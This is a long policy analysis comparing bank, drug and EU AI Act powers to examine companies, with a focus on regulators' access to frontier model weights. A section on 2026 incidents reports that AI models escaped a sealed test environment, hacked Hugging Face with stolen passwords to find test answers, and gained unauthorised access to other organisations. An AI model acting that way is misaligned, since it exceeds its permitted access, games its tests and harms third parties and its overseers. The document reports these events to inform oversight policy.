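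According to Banking Dive, Democratic senators wrote to Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the Fed had sidelined examiners following complaints from bank executives. If the Journal's report is accurate, banks gained some influence over who examined them without any change in the law.

These changes barely affected examiners' right to inspect a bank's affairs, but narrowed what they could make the bank do. A similar rule for AI could badly weaken an examiner. METR, for example, doubted Anthropic's monitoring but agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low. Under a material-harm test, an examiner who reached the same conclusions might be unable to require better monitoring until more dangerous models had arrived.

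### What would carry over to AI developers

Unlike bank examiners, an embedded AI evaluator cannot insist on entry, stay for years or impose penalties, though it may be able to tell the public more.

| | US bank examiner | UK skilled person | Company auditor | Embedded AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of access | Statute | Regulator's order | Company law and the need for audited accounts | Developer's consent |
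| If the company refuses | Penalties, up to receivership | Action by the regulator or a court | No clean opinion | Usually a public report of the refusal |
| Power to require repairs | Yes | No, but the regulator can act | No | No |
| Who learns the findings | Regulator and bank | Regulator and firm | The public sees the opinion | The public, after redactions |

Bills that would put government evaluators inside AI companies would make the last column more like the first. If the bills also copied the secrecy of bank examinations, the public might learn less than it now does from METR. A law could avoid this by requiring a public summary of each examination and letting outside experts see the evidence under security rules.

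A right to examine "all the affairs" of a developer would also leave gaps. Bank examiners can do most of their work with documents, data and interviews. An examiner of AI models needs to run experiments on the weights, which takes computing power, tools and help from the developer's engineers. The law should therefore require the developer to provide them.

The greatest difference is that a bank can redesign its network or repair a weakness after a leak, while a developer cannot make stolen weights stop working. Bank examiners sometimes take away very sensitive files, such as plans of a bank's computer network, and regulators have lost control of such material. In 2025 the OCC told Congress that intruders had gained access to highly sensitive information, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026).

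Bank regulators now want to hold fewer copies of banks' sensitive material. In July 2026, the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC issued their *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach*. Examiners will consider reading the most sensitive material on the bank's premises, viewing it directly on the bank's systems, or accepting redacted versions. SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators*, a guide from a financial industry group, recommends similar methods. Reading material on the bank's premises or systems is close to hosted weight access, and the regulators are willing to consider it without giving up their power to compel access.

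In the July statement, regulators also promise to tell banks within 72 hours if a breach exposes the banks' confidential information. Banks cannot enforce that promise, yet they must report their own serious breaches within 36 hours (Pape, 2026, *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*). An AI developer forced to admit examiners could fairly ask that breach reporting be binding on both sides.

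Under the statement, a bank can argue that a file is too sensitive to copy, but examiners can still take it if they decide they need it for their records. That is reasonable for a network plan, but the law should rule out copying model weights from the start, since hosted access is enough for the tests.

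## How drug regulators get access and what outsiders can see

A drug company may not sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it, and the company must supply the evidence. The regulator can therefore demand trial data, factory details and samples as a condition of approval. It can also inspect the company, as a bank examiner would. Outside researchers have no such power. One group spent about four years getting the full trial reports on the flu drug Tamiflu.

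### Approval as leverage

In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine its maker had not tested for toxicity. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which made companies submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. Since 1962 companies have also had to show that the drug works.

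If an FDA reviewer finds a gap in the evidence, the agency can withhold approval until the company fills it, without having to prove that the drug is harmful or ask a court for an order. If a company expects to sell $1.2 billion of a drug each year, it loses $100 million in sales for every month of delay, so it has little reason to argue for long over a data file.

The FDA has similar leverage before a drug reaches the market. A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the US must first send the agency its animal results, manufacturing information and trial plan, and then wait 30 days. The FDA can stop the trial if it thinks the risks are unreasonable.

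An application for a new drug normally includes results for each patient as well as the company's analysis, so FDA statisticians can repeat the company's calculations and try different assumptions. Suppose a company gives a drug to 100 patients and a placebo to another 100. 80 patients finish the trial on the drug, and 60 of them improve, which is 75%. 95 patients finish on the placebo, and 55 of them improve, which is 58%. If the statisticians count everyone who dropped out as a failure, the figures become 60% and 55%, and most of the drug's advantage disappears. A reader who saw only the company's percentages could not do this check.

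Re-examining raw data can also clear a drug. In 2010 an FDA reviewer, Thomas Marciniak, read individual patient records from a trial of the diabetes drug Avandia and found heart problems missing from the trial's count. The FDA restricted the drug that year, partly because of other evidence, and required an independent re-examination of the trial. Researchers at Duke University largely confirmed the trial's original result, and the FDA lifted most of the restrictions in 2013.

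The application also describes the ingredients, the manufacturing process and the tests for purity. The FDA can ask for four samples of the drug, each large enough for its laboratories to run every test in the application three times. For generic drugs, the laboratory that compares the copy with the original must keep samples of both so that inspectors can later check what it tested. FlashProve's commitments would similarly tie an AI developer to the exact weights that an auditor examined.

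### Inspections under section 704

Section 704 of the 1938 Act, in Title 21 of the U.S. Code, gives the FDA its power to inspect. Its officers can enter a drug factory or warehouse at reasonable times after showing their credentials and a written notice. They can examine everything there that bears on a possible violation, including records, processes and controls. They cannot inspect pricing or financial data, or most sales and personnel records. They must leave a receipt for any samples they take. Courts have upheld these inspections when the FDA conducts them reasonably.

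The FDA can also demand records without visiting, but it must describe what it wants and explain why. The company pays to supply them. A 2022 amendment confirms that inspectors may visit the places where a company or its contractors ran or analysed a trial, copy the records and use the electronic systems that hold them. A similar clause in an AI law could cover a developer's testing contractors and the cloud company that runs its servers.

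Some medical device makers can choose a private inspector from those the FDA has accredited. The inspector may not make or sell regulated products, or have a material or financial tie to a company that does. Each year it must publish how well it and its staff have complied with the conflict-of-interest rules, and the FDA audits its work. METR might fail the conflict-of-interest test if a regulator counted free tokens from developers as a material tie.

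The most useful rule for AI is the penalty for obstructing an inspection. Since 2012, if the owner of a drug factory delays, denies or limits an inspection, or refuses entry, the drugs made there are legally considered adulterated and are illegal to sell, even if the FDA finds nothing wrong with them. Congress extended the rule to medical devices in 2017.

The FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device* (2024) gives examples of conduct that may trigger the rule. A factory might leave an inspector waiting in a conference room without documents, send its staff home, or hand over a spreadsheet with columns deleted or sorting disabled. Blacking out information the FDA is entitled to see also counts. The agency accepts reasonable explanations, such as the time needed to translate records or a rule that visitors to a sterile area must wear protective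 clothing.

An AI law would need the same level of detail, because a developer can obstruct an audit without openly refusing it. Making it illegal to sell a model whose developer obstructs an audit would be a strong deterrent. But regulators might hesitate to enforce that rule against a model many businesses depended on, just as they sometimes hesitate to act against drugs in short supply.

### What officials risk by leaking secrets

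Companies are more willing to hand over recipes and unpublished data if officials have to keep them confidential. The 1938 Act makes it a crime to reveal trade secrets obtained through the FDA's powers to anyone outside a short list that includes department officials and the courts. A first offence can bring up to a year in prison. A separate law on federal employees carries a similar sentence, and offenders also lose their jobs. Trade secrets are exempt from public requests for government records.

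Officials can misuse secrets without publishing them. Cheng Yi Liang, an FDA chemist, used information from an internal database to trade drug companies' shares before the agency announced its decisions. His profits and avoided losses came to about $3.7 million, and he received a five-year prison sentence in 2012. An examiner who knew that an AI developer's next model was unexpectedly strong, or in trouble, could profit in the same way.

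### How Ranbaxy deceived inspectors

These powers do not stop a company from inventing its data. Gary Buehler, who ran the FDA's generic drugs office for ten years, said in 2009 of companies' submissions, "We depend on that information to be truthful." *Dirty medicine* (Eban, 2013) describes how the Indian drug maker Ranbaxy exploited that trust.

In 2004 the World Health Organization inspected a laboratory that had tested Ranbaxy's AIDS drugs and found identical results for different patients. Ranbaxy's head of research asked an employee, Dinesh Thakur, to check the company's other products. Late that year, Ranbaxy's directors learned that the company had fabricated some of the data for more than 200 products in over 40 countries. That December the FDA inspected Ranbaxy's factory at Paonta Sahib in northern India and found nothing wrong.

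Thakur left the company and wrote to the FDA in August 2005. Officials found his information credible, but they gave Ranbaxy almost three months' notice of their next inspection, as was usual for inspections abroad. In January 2006 Thakur warned them that senior managers were at the factories producing documents for the inspectors to find. The inspectors who reached Paonta Sahib on 20 February knew where to look this time. They found that the company routinely threw away raw data and kept drug samples in its testing chambers without records of what they were.

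The FDA then took years to stop the sales. In June 2006 it said it would not consider new applications from Paonta Sahib until the company fixed the problems, but drugs already on the market stayed on sale. Investigators raided Ranbaxy's US headquarters in February 2007. In September 2008 the FDA blocked imports of about 30 drugs from two factories. In February 2009 it announced that Paonta Sahib had falsified data in approved and pending applications (FDA, 2009).

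Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty on 13 May 2013, nearly eight years after Thakur's letter. The company agreed to pay $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims, according to HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013). Prosecutors charged no executives. Eban notes that the FDA had meanwhile let Ranbaxy keep the exclusive right to sell the first generic version of the cholesterol drug Lipitor, and that this generic brought in $600 million in six months.

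The FDA had a legal right to inspect the factory throughout, but it lacked inside information in 2004 and the element of surprise in 2006. It also had too few inspectors abroad. US regulators visited only 11% of foreign drug factories in 2009, compared with 40% of domestic ones. The agency said in May 2025 that it would make more unannounced inspections abroad. Thakur received $48.6 million as the whistleblower, according to Business Standard, though he had risked his career and feared for his family's safety long before he knew of any reward. If an AI law relied on inspections alone, regulators would miss the kind of help he gave.

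Ranbaxy also claimed that its consultant's audits were confidential, and in 2008 prosecutors had to ask a court to order the company to hand them over. A law on AI audits should specify whether the regulator can read audits that a developer commissions.

The FDA acted much faster once it had agreed on the consequences with Ranbaxy in advance. In 2012 Ranbaxy accepted a court-supervised settlement that let the agency extend restrictions to other factories. FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma* shows that inspectors reported problems at a factory in Toansa on 11 January 2014 and that the agency barred the factory from supplying the US market 12 days later.

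### Europe's move towards raw data

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses many new drugs for the whole EU, has long relied on study reports and summaries that drug companies write. These contain combined results that assessors cannot easily break down or reanalyse, as *EMA Evaluates Access to Raw Data from Clinical Trials* explains. The agency's scientific committee could request patient-level data but did not receive it by default, according to Rueckbeil's *Clinical trials raw data pilot* (2024).

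In September 2022, EMA began a pilot in which companies could submit such data voluntarily. EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation* covers the first five cases. In a survey, 83% of participants saw some added value in having the data from the start, such as a better understanding of the evidence or fewer questions for the company. They thought deeper analysis was most useful for complex applications and for drugs whose benefits might not outweigh their risks.

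This is weak evidence about catching deception, because the figure measures participants' opinions rather than errors found, and a company with something to hide would be unlikely to volunteer. The trial does show that a regulator needs specialist staff as well as a legal right. European agencies were short of statistical programmers and other specialists, and EMA found that outside contractors could be less flexible if it fixed their tasks and deadlines in advance. An AI regulator that hired a laboratory to study weights would face the same problem when an early result called for a different experiment.

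By June 2025 the trial had grown to ten cases, and EMA had extended it indefinitely. Psarelli (2025), in *Submission of clinical study data at EMA*, suggested that assessors might reserve detailed analysis for complex applications or uncooperative companies. The European Commission's proposal for new drug laws envisaged companies routinely submitting patient-level data with their initial applications. Pink Sheet's *EMA Eyes 2028 For US-Style Routine Submission Of Clinical Trial Raw Data* reports that the agency is aiming for 2028. The new laws take effect on 23 December 2026, but most provisions will not apply until December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026).

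### The fight for the Tamiflu data

Governments stockpiled Tamiflu in case of a flu pandemic, with the UK alone spending £424 million. They hoped the drug would prevent serious complications as well as shorten the illness, and a 2006 review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, supported that hope.

In July 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, noticed that the claim that Tamiflu reduces complications of flu depended on a paper that combined ten trials run by the drug's maker, Roche. Only two of the ten had appeared in medical journals. Tom Jefferson and his Cochrane colleagues asked Roche for the other eight. Roche offered data under a confidentiality agreement that would have kept the agreement itself secret, and the reviewers refused to sign. In December they published an updated review without the eight unpublished trials and concluded that the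 evidence on complications was insufficient.

Roche then promised the full study reports but sent only parts of them. The researchers also asked EMA for the reports. EMA had recently become more open after other Cochrane researchers complained to the European Ombudsman. In 2011 EMA released more than 25,000 pages on Tamiflu, but its files were incomplete too. The medical journal *BMJ* campaigned for the rest, and Roche handed over the full reports in 2013.

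The final Cochrane review, published in April 2014, drew on 20 Tamiflu trials with 9,623 participants. In adults, the drug shortened symptoms from 7 days to 6.3. The researchers found no good evidence that it reduced hospital admissions or serious complications. Reports of pneumonia fell, but the drop was not significant in the trials that recorded the diagnosis on a more detailed form. About one extra adult vomited for every 22 treated.

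Researchers still disagreed about the drug after gaining full access. In 2015 Joanna Dobson and colleagues, with funding from a foundation that Roche supported, published an analysis of patient-level data that was more favorable to the drug. They focused on people with confirmed flu and found that those given the drug had fewer hospital admissions and fewer chest infections that needed antibiotics. Jefferson's team had counted everyone who received the drug, since doctors often prescribe it without a test. Both teams explained their choices and worked from largely the same trials, so readers could judge those choices in a way that readers of METR's redacted findings on Anthropic could not.

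The FDA had been cautious about Tamiflu from the start. The label it approved stated that the drug had not been shown to prevent serious bacterial complications, while the European label reported a reduction in chest infections. The FDA's better access to data may have contributed to this difference, though regulators can also disagree about the same evidence.

### What researchers can get now

In October 2014, EMA adopted a policy of publishing the study reports that companies submit with their applications. The first reports appeared two years later. The agency suspended most publication in December 2018, while it was moving from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit, and restarted in September 2023 with drugs that contained new active substances. Readers can see how a company designed and analysed its trials, but not patients' identities or commercially confidential passages. EMA once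 planned to release patient-level data too, but has not done so.

Researchers can request other documents from the agency. In January 2020, the EU's Court of Justice rejected drug companies' argument that study reports should be presumed confidential. In the US, the FDA publishes much of its reviewers' analysis after it approves a new drug, and in 2025 it started publishing letters declining approval.

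Outsiders get access to patient-level data mostly through voluntary schemes such as Vivli, Yale University's YODA Project and ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, where companies decide which trials to offer. A researcher proposes a question, usually to an independent panel. If the panel approves, the researcher signs an agreement and typically analyses the data on a secure server that doesn't allow downloads.

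| Evidence | FDA | EMA | Outside researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study reports | With the application | With the application | Many, through EMA, with redactions |
| Patient-level data | Routinely for new drugs | On request, or through the voluntary trial | Some trials, usually on a secure server |
| Manufacturing details | Yes | Yes | Very little |
| Samples | On request | On request | Products they can buy |

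A secure server protects patients' privacy but can make reviewing their records very slow. In 2015 Joanna Le Noury and colleagues published a reanalysis of Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in teenagers. The original paper had called the drug effective and generally well tolerated, but they found it neither effective nor safe. GlaxoSmithKline, which had run the trial, gave them access to about 77,000 pages of patient records through a remote desktop. They spent around 1,000 hours on the records and got through those of 93 of the 275 patients. Someone studying model weights on a developer's servers could also lose most of a six-week visit to poor tools.

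### What would carry over to model weights

Approval before release is the most valuable power to copy from drug regulators, because a developer that withheld evidence would delay its own sales. But this approval would come too late for models that cause harm inside the company before release. Drug law also requires companies to get permission before human trials, and a comparable AI rule could require a developer to get permission before giving a new model access to the company's code and computers.

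The comparison with drug regulation is weak on the standard of proof. The FDA can ask for controlled trials, and statisticians broadly agree on how to judge them. Nobody has an equivalent test that shows a model will not deceive its developer. Without one, a regulator could delay harmless models or approve dangerous ones.

Drug regulators' access to raw data would carry over well to AI. The closest equivalent to a patient's record is the full transcript of a test run. Suppose a developer reports that its model misbehaved in 100 of 5,000 runs, or 2%. The transcripts might show that the developer had discarded another 500 runs as technical errors, and that the model had misbehaved in 200 of those. Adding those 200 runs back would raise the rate to 300 out of 5,200, or nearly 6%. A regulator could find this without access to the weights if the developer had kept all the transcripts and had to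 submit them.

The FDA's practice of taking samples only partly suits model weights. A laboratory that receives a few hundred pills uses them up in testing. A chemist might work out what is in them, but would still need ingredients and a factory to make more, and approval to sell them. A full test of a model requires all of its weights, which are the entire product, and anyone who holds them can copy them at almost no cost. The regulator should therefore choose which model to test, as the FDA chooses its samples, but run the tests on machines that already hold the weights.

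Criminal penalties for leaks would deter a regulator's staff, but not foreign hackers. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) disclosed that attackers had broken into its systems and reached documents about Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine, some of which later appeared online. Making the vaccine would still have required specialised equipment and materials, whereas stolen model weights are ready to run.

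## The European Commission's power to order access to weights

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can order a developer to give it access to a frontier model's weights and can fine the developer for refusing. This power comes from the AI Act and took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission only needs grounds to check a model, whereas a competition claimant has to prove that the developer is dominant and a judge can order access only in a lawsuit. Only the Commission and the experts it appoints can use the power. By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any order under it.

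### From information requests to fines

The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains. Article 55 also requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these developers.

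The Commission's powers escalate, starting with *Article 91* of the AI Act, which lets it request the technical documentation that the Act requires and any other information it needs to check compliance. Before a request is sent, the AI Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. The request must set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

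The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office go further and evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of EU member states. It needs one of two grounds:

1. It wants to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, and the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient.
2. It wants to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel.

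The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts in June, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel can issue an alert by simple majority, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. The AI Office can investigate a systemic risk without an alert, so a divided panel cannot block an investigation.

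The Commission can then request access to the model. It must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for failing to provide access. Before making the request, it may hold another structured dialogue about the developer's internal tests and safeguards.

*Article 101* lets the European Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently failing to give access. The €15 million maximum matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph (2026) estimates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that 3% of Alphabet's turnover would exceed €9 billion. Christoph puts the maximum fine for refusing access at 1%, but Article 101 applies the 3% maximum to refusals too.

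Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and consider the reply. The developer has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It can challenge any fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

Unlike American bank examiners, the Commission has no power under these articles to enter a developer's offices or question staff under oath. If a team switched off a monitor and left no record, the Commission would learn of it only by asking the right question or hearing from a whistleblower. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has opened a whistleblower channel.

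### Hosted access or a copy

Article 92 mentions APIs, source code and "further appropriate technical means and tools", but not weights. The Commission filled that gap with the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which has been in force since 10 August. Article 2 of the Regulation lists what an access decision may cover:

- APIs and internal access
- source code
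- model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while someone is interacting with it

The decision may cover every level of access that the developer's employees have, and it can go further. On paper, this includes all the white-box techniques described earlier. Steering, for example, would count as modifying the system's state.

The Commission can also set minimum requirements for speed and capacity. The developer must not impose constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation. These rules should help evaluators avoid the slow remote access that hampered the paroxetine reanalysis. However, the Regulation does not settle who pays for the computing.

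Article 2 refers to "access to model weights" without specifying whether the files stay on the developer's servers. Most of the wording fits hosted access. The Commission would have little need for access to the hosting infrastructure if it always received a copy, and employees normally work on weights where the company keeps them. The access must also be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation, and Article 78 of the AI Act limits authorities to data they strictly need. An evaluator can run nearly every known test through hosted access, so the Commission would struggle to justify taking a copy.

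But the list of access types is open-ended, and the Commission sets the conditions. It could argue for a copy of the weights if a developer's servers kept failing, or if it had evidence that the developer was secretly swapping in a different model. No court has ruled on this, but the most reasonable interpretation is that the Commission can order hosted weight access whenever the evaluation requires it, and a copy only if hosted access would not work.

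The Regulation is less clear about evidence outside the finished model. Article 92 covers the "model concerned", and a developer could argue that this excludes earlier checkpoints. The Commission can request training records and decision logs under Article 91, but it would have to rely on the developer to find and supply them.

### Switching off the developer's logs

The Commission can make a developer disable any logging that could track the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise the developer could read the logs and prepare explanations.

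But disabling the logs also removes a safeguard against theft. If a thief stole an expert's login during a two-week evaluation and started copying weights, the developer's security team might notice the unusual downloads in the logs and cancel the login. Without logs, the team might not learn of the theft until the weights appeared elsewhere, and it would have no record of who had taken them.

The Commission could avoid much of this risk by disabling only the logs that reveal the content of its tests. The developer could still record how much data left its servers. The Regulation does not require this compromise but allows it, since the Commission may disable logging only "to the extent necessary". Limits on outbound data could also stay in place, because they restrict copying without recording the Commission's questions.

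According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, the draft would have let the Commission order developers to "disable and remove" logging measures. The final version keeps only "disable".

### Which experts the Commission can send

The Commission can send its own staff or appoint independent experts. To appoint experts, it can choose members of the Scientific Panel directly, invite applications, keep a standing list of approved experts, or buy services through EU procurement rules. A developer can send "reasoned observations" if it thinks an expert is unqualified or biased, but it cannot veto anyone. A developer therefore has much less control over these evaluators than OpenAI has over Transluce's team.

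The experts must be independent of all AI developers. Under Article 3 of the Regulation, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as any contracts the expert has had with the developer in question "or any other provider" over at least the previous 12 months.

This rule could count against the people with the most relevant experience. METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce all have current agreements with developers. Transluce's six-week pilot should end in mid-January 2027, so the agreement would remain relevant until at least mid-January 2028. METR would have the same problem if it evaluated a Google model, because its contracts with Google's rivals count too. METR's free tokens might also count as shared resources.

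A past contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, because the Commission only has to take it into account. METR could point to its public criticism of Anthropic's risk reports as evidence of independence. But a developer facing a damaging evaluation would have good reason to object to METR, and a cautious Commission might choose an academic instead. Few academics have worked on a closed frontier model, though many have studied the internals of open-weight models.

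The rule is still sensible, because without it an evaluator could examine a developer for the Commission and, months later, depend on that developer's goodwill for its next project. The Commission could give itself more evaluators to choose from by funding some well enough that they need no agreements with developers, though under the Regulation it must also consider whether it has appointed an evaluator before.

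Appointed experts must keep business secrets and other sensitive information confidential. The Regulation does not require the Commission to publish evaluation results, so the public might learn as little from them as it does from bank examinations.

### What outside researchers can get

Two other EU schemes give outsiders a larger role. The first is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Mistral AI. They promise to have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk before release. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they have searched for a qualified evaluator without success.

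Signatories also promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model after release, including its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers can provide this access through an API, on their premises or on hardware they supply, so the Code does not oblige them to hand over private weights. They promise not to train on the evaluators' test questions without permission, and not to sue evaluators who act in good faith.

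The Code's main weakness is that developers choose the evaluators and decide what access is appropriate. An evaluator they turn away cannot enforce the Code. The Commission can ask a signatory how it meets its legal duties, but breaking the Code is not in itself an offence under the Act. Meta, the most prominent company that did not sign, must show in some other way that it complies with Article 55.

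The second scheme, part of the EU's law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, comes much closer to giving independent researchers a right of access. It covers very large platforms and search engines, which are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher who wants to study systemic risks on one of them can apply to a national regulator for data. The regulator checks that the researcher belongs to a research organization, is independent of commercial interests, discloses their funding, can keep the data secure and needs the requested data. If the researcher meets these conditions, the regulator orders the platform to provide it.

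The platform has 15 days to ask for changes if access would create serious security problems or expose trade secrets, and it must suggest an alternative. Researchers must publish their results free of charge. In December 2025, two years after opening proceedings, the Commission fined the platform X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data under a related rule.

| | AI Act evaluation | Code of Practice | Digital Services Act |
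|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Commission staff and experts it appoints | Independent evaluators | Vetted researchers |
| Who chooses them | The Commission | The developer | A national regulator |
| What they get | Up to employee-level access, including weights | "Appropriate" access, usually to run tests | Data about a platform |
| If the company refuses | Fine of up to 3% of turnover | Closer scrutiny by the AI Office | Fine of up to 6% of turnover |
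| What the public learns | Whatever the Commission decides to publish | A summary from the developer, in some cases | The researcher's published results |

The Digital Services Act's scheme for vetted researchers covers data from designated platforms, so a researcher cannot use it to demand the weights of a frontier model. But it shows that a regulator can vet both a researcher and a research question, then compel a company to cooperate. A similar scheme for AI could let approved laboratories run their own experiments through hosted weight access and publish the results after a security check.

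### The summer 2026 incidents

The AI Office's first major case began before its powers took effect. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, had broken out of a sealed test environment. Faegre Drinker reports that the models found previously unknown software flaws and used them and stolen passwords to hack into Hugging Face's servers. They were looking for the answers to a security test. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* reports that technical details presented in August showed many instances of the models sharing ways to break in.

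Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. MLex (2026) reports that by early September, OpenAI's models had also targeted a German website.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 AI companies on 24 August. The requests were not limited to the incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, lists three topics: security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape; external evaluation; and how developers monitor the use of their models.

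OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the incidents. The office found them insufficient and sent both companies further requests, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October. The same day, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about models escaping control. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

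On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission therefore seems not to have ordered access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models by then.

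A formal investigation is a procedure that can lead to a fine. It would not itself give the Commission access to weights, which the Commission can order before, during or without an investigation. If the Commission finds the answers incomplete, it will have the first ground for an evaluation under Article 92. It could also rely on the second ground, systemic risk, since models that escape and attack other companies are a fairly clear example.

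### Whether the Act covers models in testing

OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the incidents fall outside the Act because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing but can once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers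 in the EU.

Scannell is right about the ordinary meaning of the words. A developer places a model on the market by supplying it, and a model that breaks out has not been supplied to anyone. The exception for real-world testing does not help much either, because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose.

Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument than the escape itself does. It requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale or use. This supports the view of Bloomberg's sources that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment, even though they happened during internal research. The duty would have little effect on development if the exemption covered everything before release.

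GPT-5.6 Sol may not qualify for the exemption. MLex describes the models that attacked Hugging Face as unreleased, but The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* calls Sol OpenAI's flagship and says a public leaderboard had ranked it that month. If OpenAI had already released Sol in the EU, the company could not easily claim that it was testing Sol before release.

Unreleased models are a harder case. The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. One of the Act's recitals gives this view some support, because it excludes purely internal uses only if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An internal model that writes code for a company's products might count, but a model kept only in a test environment probably would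 not.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said a case-by-case approach does not give enough legal certainty. He thinks the EU should change the law if the exemption covers escaped models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, argued that the Act should not leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

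The answer will determine which weights the Commission can examine. If the exemption covers the unreleased OpenAI model, the Commission could still evaluate the models OpenAI sells in Europe, but not necessarily the most capable model involved in the breach. The three outside researchers who investigated at OpenAI's offices faced the same limit.

### Industry's objection to the access list

The Commission consulted the public on its draft Regulation from 12 March to 9 April 2026, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The software industry group BSA (2026) objected to the open-ended list of access types, particularly weights, hosting infrastructure and employee-level access. It wanted the Commission to stay within the scope EU legislators had agreed. Another industry group, CCIA Europe (2026), wrote that the draft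 would "benefit from significant improvements". The Future of Life Institute (2026) supported the list as a useful clarification of Article 92.

BSA's objection has some legal force. Under EU law, the Commission can use an implementing regulation to specify how a law applies, but not to add to it. The legislators named source code in Article 92 and could have named weights as well. A developer ordered to give access could ask the EU courts to annul the decision on the ground that the Regulation goes further than the Act allows.

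The Commission would probably win a dispute over access to weights. Article 92 gives it access to "the general-purpose AI model", and a model cannot run without its weights. The phrase "further appropriate technical means and tools" is also broad enough to include white-box tests. BSA would have a stronger argument against employee-level access if the Commission used that access to read staff messages or explore systems unrelated to the model, because Article 92 covers access to a model, not to a whole company.

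The final Regulation kept the disputed list, but developers gained some protection. The Commission dropped the power to make them remove logging measures and extended the minimum time for replying to preliminary findings from 14 days to 21.

### Staff and security at the Commission

The Commission may find it harder to use deep access than to order it. The AI Office's unit for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 people in July 2026, according to The Next Web. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, put the number at over 40 in a parliamentary answer. Either way, the unit was about the size of METR, with little more than one person for each company that received the August requests.

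Five members of the European Parliament warned the Commission in May that the AI Office's resources did not match its tasks. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain recommending at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Appointed experts can fill some of the gap, but few people have the necessary skills, and many of these people work for developers or have recent contracts with them.

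The Next Web reports that in the months before August, the AI Office and its outside evaluators also had trouble getting voluntary access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The Commission has promised a blueprint for structured access. It can now back its requests with a legal threat, but it would still need staff who could design a white-box experiment, notice an odd result and change the plan.

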